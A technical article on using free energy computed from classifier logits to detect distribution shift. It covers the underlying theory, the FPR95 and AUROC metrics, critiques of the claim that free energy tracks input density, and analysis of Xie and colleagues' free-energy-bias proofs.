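# Free energy in energy-based models as a signal of distribution shift

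## Energy-based models, distribution shift and the measures of detection

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns each combination of its variables a number, called the energy, which is lower for more compatible combinations. An input's free energy is computed from its energies with all possible labels, and tends to be lower for inputs like the training data than for other inputs. Researchers have used this difference to flag unfamiliar inputs, choose examples worth labelling and adapt models to new conditions. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier can be treated as an energy-based model without changing the network, so free energy can also be computed for classifiers that weren't designed as energy-based models.

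### Energy as a score of fit

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, introduce the idea with a picture x and a label y from a short list: human, animal, airplane, car, truck. The energy function E(x, y) takes a picture and a label together and returns a number. For a photograph of a truck, a good model returns a low energy with the label "truck", a somewhat higher one with "car" and a much higher one with "animal". To make a prediction, the model computes the energy of the picture with each label and outputs the label whose energy is lowest:

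y* = argmin over y of E(x, y)

With five labels, this takes five evaluations. Image classification is one of the easier tasks. In handwriting recognition, every possible English sentence is a candidate label, so the program has to search for a good one.

Energies come in arbitrary units, and only their order matters for prediction. A model that assigns three labels energies of 2, 7 and 9 makes the same choice as one that assigns them 200, 201 and 950. LeCun and colleagues warn that the energies of two separately trained models need not share a scale. A cut-off chosen for one network therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

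They also list detection among the uses of a model. A face detector compares the energy of the label "face" with a threshold, so training has to make that energy rise as the image looks less like a face. Training a model only to rank the right label first is a weaker requirement. Whether a network trained that way is also good at detection is more or less the central question in all the work on free energy.

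### The Gibbs distribution and the partition function

Sometimes a ranking of labels is too little and one wants probabilities. The usual conversion is the Gibbs distribution:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σ exp(−E(x, y′)/T), where the sum runs over all labels y′

T is a positive constant called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the label with the lowest energy. The formulas below assume T = 1, where a label is about 2.7 times as probable as one whose energy is one unit higher. The resulting probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but how good they are as estimates depends entirely on how well training shaped E.

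The denominator bears the name partition function. Over ten or a thousand labels it is a short sum. The trouble starts when one wants a probability density over the inputs themselves, a statement of how likely a given picture is to turn up at all. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, write such a density as the exponential of minus the input's energy, divided by a constant. With free energy F(x) as the energy of the input alone, this becomes:

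p(x) = exp(−F(x)) / Z

Z is also a partition function, but it sums exp(−F(x)) over every possible input. From here on, "partition function" and Z refer to this sum. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are roughly 10 to the power 7,400 different images, too many for any computer to go through. Averaging over a random sample doesn't work either, because nearly all random images are noise, and the sample would almost surely miss the rare regions that might dominate the sum. Grathwohl and colleagues note that for most energy functions, one can neither compute Z nor reliably estimate it.

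The model's densities at two inputs can still be compared. Z is the same for all inputs to one model, so it cancels when one density is divided by another, giving p(a)/p(b) = exp(F(b) − F(a)). If picture a has a free energy 4 units below that of picture b, the model's density at a is about 55 times as high. The model's density may not match the real frequency of pictures, because standard classifier training contains no term for fitting it.

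### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with K classes turns a picture into K raw numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits for cat, dog and airplane are 5, 2 and 0, their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

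The softmax is a Gibbs distribution in which the energy of each label is minus its logit. The cat label has energy −5, the dog label −2 and the airplane label 0, and the most probable class has the lowest energy. Adding 10 to all three logits would lower every energy by 10 without changing the probabilities, so the softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which free energy retains.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make a loss small. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the example it is about 0.06 if the picture shows a cat and 3.06 if it shows a dog. In terms of energies, for a picture x with correct label y:

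loss = E(x, y) + log Σ exp(−E(x, y′))

Reducing the first term lowers the energy of the correct label, while reducing the second raises the energies of all the labels, most strongly those to which the model currently gives a high probability. The net effect is to lower the energy of the correct label and raise the energies of the wrong ones. LeCun and colleagues explain that the second term is needed because, with many architectures, a loss that only lowered the energy of correct answers could be minimized by a useless model with the same energy everywhere.

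### How the terms came from physics

In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy of a system is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. The same definition applies to any set of configurations with energies. *The Free Energy*, a University of Toronto lecture slide, connects this to machine learning by stating that, with the data held fixed, choosing configurations with probability proportional to exp(−E) minimises free energy. At temperature 1, the minimum equals minus the log of the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations. Later work computes this quantity from a classifier's logits.

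Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski brought these ideas into neural networks in 1983 with the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random. Maddison (2014), in *Tutorial*, gives the probability of a whole pattern of on and off units as exp(−E)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible patterns. A network of 100 units has about 10^30 patterns. In the restricted Boltzmann machine, which Paul Smolensky described in 1986, some units hold the data, the others are hidden, and connections run only between the two groups. The free energy of a data pattern in this model comes from a sum over all settings of the hidden units. In a classifier, the sum is over the labels and is much shorter.

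Grathwohl and colleagues count restricted Boltzmann machines among the earliest energy-based models, and describe a long period of little development before researchers began to train large ones with deep networks. The 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues dates from that period. Its contribution was to treat classifiers, regression and sequence models as cases of one scheme, and to argue for avoiding normalised probabilities where the application doesn't require them. Its sign convention can confuse readers who move between papers. The tutorial writes free energy without the leading minus sign, while Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) include it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, so "high" in one text corresponds to "low" in the other.

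The variational free energy used in neuroscience is a different quantity from the free energy of an energy-based model. *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* defines it as an upper bound on −log p(x) that depends on an approximate distribution over the hidden causes of the input.

### Source, target and two kinds of shift

For a network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs, the source is the distribution that produced its training photographs, and the target is the distribution that produces the photographs it is given afterwards. If the two differ, a distribution shift has occurred. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides these shifts into the usual two types.

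For a network trained to label photographs as "cat" or "dog", cartoon drawings of cats and dogs are a covariate shift. The pictures look different, but each still has a correct label, which the network ideally should give. A photograph of an airplane is a semantic shift, because neither label is correct and the network can't give a right answer.

The formal definitions are less settled than the examples. Researchers broadly agree that in covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each label given the picture, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift the opposite way, with p(y | x) changing and p(x) fixed. Taken literally, this definition describes a shift that free energy can't detect, because free energy depends only on the picture, so its distribution stays the same if p(x)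 does. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines semantic shift through a change in the labels and adds that such a change naturally changes p(x) too. This definition fits practice better, since pictures of different classes, such as airplanes and cats, look different.

Papers differ on which types of shift they call "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Yang and colleagues report that most work uses the term for new classes, though some also tries to detect covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the majority and treats a known class with a changed look as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts both types as OOD. Rejecting a cartoon cat is therefore an error under *COOkeD*'s definition but correct if both types count as OOD.

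Whether a system should reject unusual inputs from familiar classes depends on the application. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where a cautious system might reject any image unlike its training data, even if it shows a familiar disease. The same caution would be a nuisance in a phone app that names animals.

The choice of test sets adds to the confusion. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly of objects, and Places is a collection of scenes. Wang and colleagues point out that testing whether an ImageNet classifier rejects pictures from Places mixes new classes with a new look. To separate the two, they use ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, altered versions of ImageNet, for covariate shift, and carefully chosen classes outside the classifier's list for semantic shift. Many papers make a rougher distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD data. In *COOkeD*,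 near-OOD images differ from the source only in their classes, whereas far-OOD images also look markedly different, which makes them easier to detect.

A good score on far-OOD data may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that the detectors of its time relied on covariate shift even though they were designed to detect semantic shift, and so were liable to reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. It supports this with a simple model built on low-level image statistics, which detected covariate shift almost perfectly even though it presumably did not capture what was in the picture.

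The difference also matters for domain adaptation, the transfer of a model from a source domain to a target domain. Domain adaptation normally assumes covariate shift with the same set of classes, as Yang and colleagues note. Evidence that free energy detects new classes, such as airplanes among cats and dogs, does not yet show that it detects a change in style, such as cartoons among photographs.

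### FPR95 and AUROC

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. With free energy as the score, it accepts inputs below the threshold as familiar and flags those above it. The scores of source and OOD inputs nearly always overlap, so any threshold makes some errors. Here is an invented example with 100 images of each kind:

| Free energy | Source images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
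| −12 to −10 | 40 | 5 |
| −10 to −8 | 35 | 10 |
| −8 to −6 | 20 | 25 |
| −6 to −4 | 5 | 40 |
| −4 to −2 | 0 | 20 |

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where "positive" means accepted as source. Readers used to medical tests or alarms would expect the opposite meaning. It measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of source inputs, so lower is better. In the table, that threshold is −6, and the detector accepts 5 + 10 + 25 = 40 of the OOD images, giving an FPR95 of 40%. Setting the threshold requires only source data, but measuring FPR95 also requires OOD examples, and the result holds only for those examples.

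AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen source image has a lower free energy than a randomly chosen OOD image. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. In the example, it is 87% if pairs in the same row count as half.

So the same detector can have an AUROC of 87% and miss two in five OOD images. The measures can also rank two detectors in opposite orders, because AUROC depends on both full histograms, while FPR95 depends on a single threshold near the upper end of the source scores. This happened when Liu and colleagues tested a classifier of small everyday photographs on pictures of house numbers. Free energy had the better FPR95, and maximum softmax probability, the probability of the top class, had the better AUROC.

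Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose the detector in the table receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. It flags 60 of the OOD images and 5% of the 9,900 source images, or 495 false alarms. Only about one in nine of the 555 flagged images is OOD.

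## How a model assigns free energy to an input

An energy function assigns an energy to each pair of picture and label. Free energy combines the energies for all the labels into a single score for the picture, using exponentials and a logarithm. This formula follows from ordinary probability once the energies define a probability for every pair.

### From pairs to single inputs

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, begin with a Gibbs distribution over such pairs:

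p(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Z

Z adds up exp(−E(x, y)/T) over every possible picture and every label, so that the probabilities of all pairs sum to 1. A given picture can occur with the label "truck", with the label "car" and so on. Its own probability is the sum over those pairs:

p(x) = Σ exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Z, where the sum runs over all labels y

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −T gives:

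−T log p(x) = −T log Σ exp(−E(x, y)/T) + T log Z

The last term is the same for every picture. The term before it depends on the picture, and this is the free energy:

F(x) = −T log Σ exp(−E(x, y)/T)

At T = 1, the free energy F(x) is minus the log of the sum of exp(−E(x, y)) over y. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) accurately describes F as minus the log of an unnormalised density.

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the probability of a label for a given picture, and Z cancels:

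p(y | x) = exp((F(x) − E(x, y))/T)

A classifier therefore never needs Z. It only needs to know how far each label's energy lies above the picture's free energy.

Every label adds a positive term to the sum, so adding a label lowers F. At T = 1, one label with energy −5 gives a free energy of −5, two such labels give −5.69, and a thousand give −11.9. This is another reason not to reuse a ten-class model's threshold for a thousand-class model.

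### The classifier's version

In a classifier, the energy of a label is minus its logit. Writing f_k(x) for the logit of class k, the formula becomes:

F(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_k(x)/T), where the sum runs over all K classes

In the earlier example, with logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for airplane, the exponentials add up to about 156.8, and the free energy at T = 1 is −5.055. The network already computes the logits to classify the picture, so finding the free energy takes very little extra computation. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods for classifiers of plant diseases, applies the formula to an already trained network and changes only the detection score.

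Programs don't evaluate the formula quite as it stands. The exponential of 89 is too large for the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, and logits can be that large. The standard remedy is to take out the largest logit, f_max, before computing the exponentials:

F(x) = −f_max(x) − T log Σ exp((f_k(x) − f_max(x))/T)

This version also shows how close free energy is to −f_max, the negative of the largest logit. The top class contributes exactly 1 to the sum and each other class contributes between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 1 and K, and F is at most T log K below −f_max. At T = 1, this maximum difference is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, and F reaches it only when all the logits are equal. When one class dominates, the difference is close to zero, as in the cat example, where it is 0.055.

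For example, a network with three classes might output logits of (10, 2, 1) for one picture and (5, −3, −4) for another. Each logit in the second set is 5 lower than its counterpart, so the softmax probabilities are the same, with about 0.9995 for the top class. But at T = 1 the free energies are −10.0005 and −5.0005, so the density that the model defines is e^5, or about 148, times as high for the first picture as for the second.

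### What temperature does

The temperature controls how much the lower-ranked classes count. As T approaches 0, free energy approaches minus the largest logit and the other classes drop out. When T is much larger than the differences between the logits, a series expansion gives:

F(x) ≈ −T log K − (mean of the logits) − (variance of the logits)/(2T)

The first term is the same for all pictures, so at high temperature the ranking depends mostly on the mean logit. For example, a picture that the network classifies confidently might have logits of (10, −5, −5), and one where it is less sure might have (2, −1, −1). Both sets have a mean of zero. At T = 1 their free energies are −10.0 and −2.1, a gap of 7.9. At T = 1000 the gap is only 0.024, so a small difference in the mean logit could reverse the order.

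Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1000 because earlier work had found that high temperatures helped a detector based on softmax probabilities. They found that with free energy, higher temperatures made source and OOD images harder to tell apart, which they attribute to more uniform predictions. They recommend T = 1, which leaves no parameter to tune. The expansion suggests a more specific reason for the result: high temperatures make the ranking depend mainly on the mean logit, which ordinary training does little to make informative, as shown below. The rest of this section assumes T = 1.

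### The link to softmax confidence

Maximum softmax probability is exp(f_max) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Its logarithm is the largest logit minus the log of that sum, and minus the log of that sum is the free energy. So:

log of maximum softmax probability = F(x) + f_max(x)

Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain why softmax confidence can fail as a detection score. Images from the source distribution tend to have a larger f_max and a lower F, so adding the two terms cancels most of the difference that a detector could use.

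"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares two images using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes. The source image is from CIFAR-10, and the out-of-distribution image is a house number from the SVHN dataset. The network's confidence is 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the house number, too close for any sensible threshold to separate. Their free energies are −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

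The identity implies that the largest logits are about 11.2 and 7.1. Nearly all of the difference in free energy therefore comes from the largest logit, and a detector using only that logit would have separated the images just as well. The pair is good evidence that softmax probabilities hide information, but it gives no reason to prefer the sum over all classes to the largest logit alone. A single pair, presumably chosen because it makes the point well, also can't show how often softmax probabilities hide such information.

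A high second logit also lowers both scores, but a lower maximum softmax probability makes the input look less familiar, while a lower free energy F makes it look more familiar. With logits of (10, 0, 0), the maximum softmax probability is 0.9999 and F is −10.0. With (10, 10, 0), the probability falls to 0.5 and F falls to −10.7. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) sets out the algebra for free energy, the largest logit and maximum softmax probability side by side.

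Free energy is the better score for a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog, if both animals are similar to those in the training data. Softmax confidence is better when the network gives two classes similar probabilities because the picture is unlike anything in the training data. So one shouldn't expect either score to be better in every case, and the ranking of the three scores differed between the three network designs that the 2025 comparison examined most closely.

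### Does free energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues claim that free energy is a good detector and is also "provably aligned with the density of inputs", so inputs with high free energy rarely occur. Their proof is the equation log p(x) = −F(x) − log Z. Because Z is the same for all inputs, ranking inputs from lowest to highest free energy also ranks them from highest to lowest density.

The equation is correct for the density p that the model defines, provided Z is finite. Z is finite for images because pixel values are bounded, but a simple linear classifier with unbounded inputs has an infinite Z and therefore defines no density. Because p is defined from F, the equation would hold even for an untrained network with random weights. Detection depends on p resembling the true distribution of source images, which the equation does not show.

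Nor does cross-entropy training settle it. Choose any function c(x) that assigns a number to each picture, and add that number to all of the picture's logits. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, write out what happens to the softmax. The numerator and the denominator both gain a factor of exp(c(x)), which cancels, and every class probability stays as it was. In terms of energies, with y the correct label:

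- each energy E(x, y) becomes E(x, y) − c(x)
- the free energy F(x) becomes F(x) − c(x)
- the cross-entropy loss, E(x, y) − F(x), does not change

Grathwohl and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that adding the same number to all of an input's logits does not change a typical classifier's predictions, but does change log p(x) in their energy-based reading. They call this an extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits, and they use it by adding a loss term that trains the network to model the inputs as well. Sustek and colleagues write that standard training, which lacks such a term, does not optimise p(x) at all.

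Adding the same function c(x) to every logit can give a classifier any free energy function without changing its predictions or its loss on any example. Let q be any probability density over pictures, and set c(x) = F(x) + log q(x), where F is the original free energy. The shifted classifier's free energy is then exactly −log q(x). If q is the true density of the training photographs, free energy is lower for pictures with higher density. If q is concentrated on house numbers, free energy is lowest on house numbers, although the classifier still sorts cats from dogs as before. Setting c(x) = F(x) replaces each logit with the logarithm of its softmax probability and makes the free energy zero for every picture.

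Some of these shifts can occur in ordinary networks. The last layer of most classifiers computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that earlier layers extract from the picture. Adding the same set of weights to every class's row shifts all the logits equally, by an amount that varies from picture to picture. Algebraically, this changes the free energy but leaves the predicted probabilities the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check of such changes. It applied 100 random combinations of a common shift and a change of coordinates to a layer with 32 features and ten classes, using 1,000 random feature vectors. The largest change in any softmax probability was about 3 × 10^−14, which is rounding error.

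Reviewers of Liu and colleagues' paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS came close to this objection. One reviewer thought that alignment with density requires "self-normalized" scores, which are already log probabilities, and suggested trying log scores in place of logits. If that means log softmax probabilities, the change would make the free energy useless, because it would be zero for every input. The same reviewer made a sounder point about fine-tuning: it changes the function f, and Z with it, so the free energies before and after it aren't directly comparable.

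Another reviewer asked why the joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues detected OOD images so much less well than the free energy of an ordinary classifier. This is puzzling because JEM is a classifier explicitly trained to fit p(x), and its log density differs from minus free energy only by a constant. In the final version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that, with CIFAR-10 as the source and house numbers as the OOD images, JEM's density had an AUROC of 67%, against 91% for the free energy of a classifier not trained to fit p(x). On CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in a hundred other classes, the figures were 67% and 87%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they were 75% and 78%.

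If free energy worked because it approximates the density of the data, the model trained to fit that density, JEM, should do better. The comparison is imperfect because JEM fits its density through rough sampling and classified CIFAR-10 somewhat less accurately than the ordinary network did. The reviewer also said that the reply from Liu and colleagues answered most of these concerns. Still, the figures are some evidence against the density explanation.

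A third reviewer asked about the known failures of density models. Glow is a generative model whose density can be computed exactly, with no unknown Z. Grathwohl and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 5% against house numbers, which means it almost always gave the house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photograph. So even a model built to fit the density of its training data can be worse than guessing at detecting distribution shift. Wu and colleagues cite this unreliability as a reason not to use generative models for detection, but a few paragraphs later they justify free energy as a surrogate for −log p(x). These positions are hard to reconcile, because if density detects shift poorly, resembling density can't be the main reason that free energy detects it well.

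Some later papers have also confused the two partition functions. *ETran* (Gholami, Akbari and colleagues, 2023) uses free energy to choose among trained networks for a new task, on the theory that a network will adapt best to data that resemble its training data. The paper repeats the equation log p(x) = −F(x) − log Z, but defines Z as the sum over labels for a single input and calls it constant for all samples. That sum is exp(−F(x)), which differs between inputs. Substituting it into the equation cancels the two terms and makes log p(x) zero for every input.

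Even with the correct Z, the derivation doesn't justify comparing free energies across different networks, as ETran does, because log Z is constant only within one network. The score may well be useful for choosing a network, but experiments have to show that.

### What fixes the level of the logits in practice

The loss doesn't determine c(x), so the c(x) a real network ends up with depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the details of its training.

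The free energy of an input can depend heavily on the model's architecture. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier uses a common two-class design, with a single output f as the logit for "cat" and the logit for "dog" fixed at zero. An input confidently classified as a cat, with f = 10, has a free energy of −10.00, while one confidently classified as a dog, with f = −10, has a free energy of almost exactly 0. By this measure all dogs look unfamiliar. A network with two outputs could give the same probabilities with logits of (5, −5) for the cat and (−5, 5) for the dog, and both inputs would have a free energy of −5.00. The free energies in both designs are unrelated to how many cats or dogs the training data contained.

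In a network with one output per class, the initial weights have a lasting effect. For any training picture, the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that logit's class, minus 1 if the class is correct. These gradients always add up to zero. In the cat example, they are about −0.053 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.006 for airplane.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives a conservation law from this. For each feature, the gradients of its weights for the different classes also sum to zero. In idealised training with infinitely small steps, the sum of those weights over the classes therefore keeps its initial value. Plain gradient descent with ordinary steps preserves the sum too, because each step is proportional to the gradient. Adam generally does not, because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

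*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves a stricter result for a simpler model, in which the trainable parameters are the inputs to the softmax. The sum of those inputs never changes during training. In a classifier, the weight sums stay constant but the features change, so an image's mean logit can still drift. It can't drift very far if the sums are small, and they usually start small because the initial weights are small random numbers of either sign, which largely cancel when added over many classes.

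Weight decay makes the sums smaller still by multiplying every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. The loss has no effect on the sums, so the decay shrinks them exponentially towards zero, though this may be slow. For an image network, Kunin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which removes one part in 100,000 per step. The sums would then take about 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of their initial size.

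Suppose the process is complete, constant terms included, and the mean logit is zero for every picture. Each log probability equals its logit plus F(x), so averaging over the classes gives:

F(x) = average over the K classes of log p(y | x)

When a network's mean logit is zero, one can compute free energy from the full set of softmax probabilities, without the logits. The usual explanation of free energy's advantage over softmax confidence, which *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* also gives, is that the softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits while free energy preserves it. This is algebraically correct, but in such a network the advantage over the top probability comes from free energy's sensitivity to tiny probabilities. For example, lowering the probability of "airplane" from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten billion barely changes the confidence in "cat", but it considerably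 changes the average log probability, and therefore the free energy.

Even when the logits average zero across classes, some classes can have higher logits than others. *TriScore* (2026) reports that trained networks persistently give some classes larger logits on source data, even when the evidence for them in a particular picture is no stronger. These offsets affect the free energy. To correct them, the method measures the average logit of each class on source data and subtracts it before applying the formula. This removes a fixed offset for each class, but not a shift c(x) that varies from picture to picture.

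Architecture, initialisation and weight decay thus narrow the choice of c(x), in some networks to nearly a single one, but they don't select it for its fit to the data density. For example, two training sets of cat and dog photographs could have the same probability of "cat" for any given photograph, even if one set was taken mostly by day and the other mostly at night. A classifier that learned these probabilities perfectly, with a mean logit of zero, would assign any given photograph the same free energy whichever set it was trained on, even though the densities differ. Real classifiers are imperfect, especially on pictures far from their training data, where a connection between free energy and familiarity could still arise.

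## Why free energy is lower on source data than on target data

Adding the same number c(x) to all of an image's logits changes its free energy but not its cross-entropy loss, so a small loss does not guarantee low free energy. However, training reaches a small loss through many small steps from a random start, and those steps tend to lower the free energy of the training images. They may lower it less for target images, but showing this requires a separate, harder proof.

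### What one training step does to the energies

For an image x with correct label y, the loss is E(x, y) − F(x). A training step lowers the correct label's energy in proportion to 1 − p(y | x) and raises the energy of each wrong label c in proportion to p(c | x). Lowering the correct label's energy lowers F(x), while raising the wrong labels' energies raises it. For small changes, each label's effect on F(x) is its change in energy multiplied by its probability.

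In the earlier cat picture example, the logits are 5, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and airplane. If training adjusts the energies directly, one step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the free energy from −5.055 to −5.104. The mean logit does not change, so the whole decrease comes from the logits moving apart. Training can lower free energy in this way even though the loss does not depend on c(x).

Liu and colleagues derive the same gradient and conclude that the loss "overall pushes down" the free energy of source data. They reason that the correct label dominates the sum over labels, so free energy roughly follows that label's energy. This holds for the cat picture, but not if the picture with those logits actually shows a dog. The same step then raises the dominant cat energy by 0.95, and the free energy rises from −5.055 to −4.354. For a badly misclassified picture, training raises free energy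 at first and lowers it only once the correct label's energy is about as low as the wrong label's. The conclusion therefore applies to networks that already classify most of their training pictures correctly.

### A proof for the source sample

In *Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2021) call the difference in free energy between source and target data "free energy biases" and offer a preliminary theory of its cause. They start with a toy model, a single linear layer in which each class has its own list of weights and the energy of a class is the dot product of those weights with the input.

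Lemma 1 assumes that this model classifies a source sample (x, y) correctly. It states that the inner product of two gradients, that of the loss and that of the free energy, is then positive. In other words, a small step that lowers the loss on x also lowers F(x). The proof works the inner product out exactly:

⟨∇L, ∇F⟩ = ‖x‖² Σ p(c | x) [p(y | x) − p(c | x)], where the sum runs over the wrong labels c

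When the prediction is correct, p(y | x) is larger than every other probability, so every term is positive. (The lemma excludes the input x = 0.) The quantity also equals ‖x‖² [p(y | x) − Σ p(c | x)²], where the sum is over all labels. This form is easier to calculate with.

Lemma 2 states that one step of gradient descent on (x, y), with any positive learning rate, lowers F(x). Xie and colleagues prove this with a chain of inequalities, but concavity gives a shorter proof. In the linear model, free energy is a concave function of the weights, so along the step it never rises above the straight line given by its initial slope. That slope is negative by Lemma 1, so F(x) must fall.

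Free energy can fall even when the model's prediction is wrong. If the correct label has probability 0.39 and two wrong ones have 0.40 and 0.21, the model misclassifies the picture, but the squared probabilities add up to 0.356, which is less than 0.39, so the free energy still falls. How fast it falls depends on the model's confidence. With two classes and probability p for the correct one, the bracket equals (1 − p)(2p − 1). This is 0 at p = 0.5, so the free energy of an undecided model doesn't change to first order. The bracket reaches its maximum of 0.125 at p = 0.75 and drops to 0.0098 at p = 0.99, where the model is very confident and the free energy hardly falls.

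Theorem 1 extends the result to deep networks, under these assumptions:

- the loss is differentiable and β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved in the space of parameters
- the gradients of the loss and of the free energy are both shorter than some bound G
- the inner product of the two gradients exceeds some ε > 0
- the learning rate lies between 0 and 2ε/(βG²)

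One step on (x, y) then lowers F(x). The first-order term lowers it by at least ηε, where η is the learning rate, and the second-order term raises it by at most βG²η²/2. The upper limit on η is the value at which these two amounts are equal. The proof applies the smoothness condition to F, but the theorem assumes it only for the loss. Assuming that F also satisfies the condition fixes the proof.

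The larger weakness is that the theorem assumes the positive inner product, which was the interesting part of Lemma 1. In other architectures, a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that the inner product is positive. For example, the cat-or-dog classifier has a single output f, and the dog's logit is fixed at zero. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to "dog" for a picture of a dog, f is −1.39 and the free energy is −0.22. Training on this picture pushes f further down, so the free energy rises towards 0 even though the loss falls at every step.

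The theorem also doesn't describe the actual training runs very closely. It covers one plain gradient step on one picture. For image classification, Xie and colleagues used batches of 32 pictures and the AdaDelta optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately. A later step on other pictures might undo the fall in free energy.

The most serious gap is that both lemmas and the theorem cover only the source sample used in the training step. Free energy bias is a difference between source and target, so there would be no bias if training lowered the free energy of target pictures just as much. Xie and colleagues write that a positive inner product leads to free energy biases, but they don't prove this.

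### What the same step does to a target picture

For the linear model, it isn't hard to work out how one training step on a source sample (x_s, y) affects the free energy of a target input x_t that isn't used in that step. The calculation below is not in the paper by Xie and colleagues.

The step changes the weights of each class c by a multiple of x_s. For the correct class the multiple is η[1 − p(y | x_s)], and for any other class it is −η p(c | x_s), with the weights written so that they give logits. Each logit of x_t therefore changes by that multiple times the dot product x_s·x_t. Weighting these changes by the target's own class probabilities gives, to first order:

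change in F(x_t) = −η (x_s·x_t) [p(y | x_t) − Σ p(c | x_t) p(c | x_s)], where the sum runs over all labels c

When x_t = x_s, this reduces to the source result. The sum is the probability that two labels agree when one is drawn from the model's predictions for x_s and the other is drawn independently from its predictions for x_t.

In an example with two classes, η = 0.1, x_s = (2, 0) and x_t = (0.5, 1), the model gives class y a probability of 0.8 for the source input and 0.6 for the target input. The source input's dot product with itself is 4 and the bracket is 0.8 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.12, so its free energy falls by 0.1 × 4 × 0.12 = 0.048. The target input's dot product with the source input is 1 and the bracket is 0.6 − (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.04, so its free energy falls by only 0.004. Without the first-order approximation, the decreases are 0.0500 and 0.0042.

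The source's free energy thus falls about twelve times as far. A factor of four comes from the smaller dot product and a factor of three from the less certain prediction. Other target inputs would give different results after the same step:

| Input | Dot product with x_s | Probability of class y | Change in free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source input itself | 4 | 0.80 | −0.048 |
| Target (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.60 | −0.004 |
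| Target with nothing in common with x_s | 0 | any | 0 |
| Target that the model puts in the other class | 1 | 0.30 | +0.008 |
| Target (4, 0) | 8 | 0.94 | −0.141 |

The target's free energy rises whenever the dot product and the bracket have opposite signs. With two classes, the bracket is positive exactly when the model assigns the target to class y. So the free energy rises for targets assigned to the other class if the dot product is positive, and for targets assigned to class y if it is negative. In many image networks, the features entering the last layer are never negative, so the dot product can't be negative either.

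In the last row of the table, which matters more for the theory, the free energy of the target (4, 0) falls almost three times as far as that of the source input the model is training on. The target points in the same direction as the source input and is twice as long. The gradient step lowers free energy for inputs whose features overlap with the training input's and whose predictions agree with its label, whether they come from source or target data.

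A gap would still usually open up, because a photograph of a car presumably shares fewer features with computer-rendered cars than another rendering does, and the network is less sure of it. Over thousands of training steps, free energy would then fall further on renderings than on photographs. In a deep network, the inner product of the gradients of F(x_t) and the loss on x_s replaces the formula, and I know of no general reason why it should be smaller for target pictures. Whether it is smaller depends on the data and the network, so it needs to be measured.

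### Renderings, photographs and a held-out half

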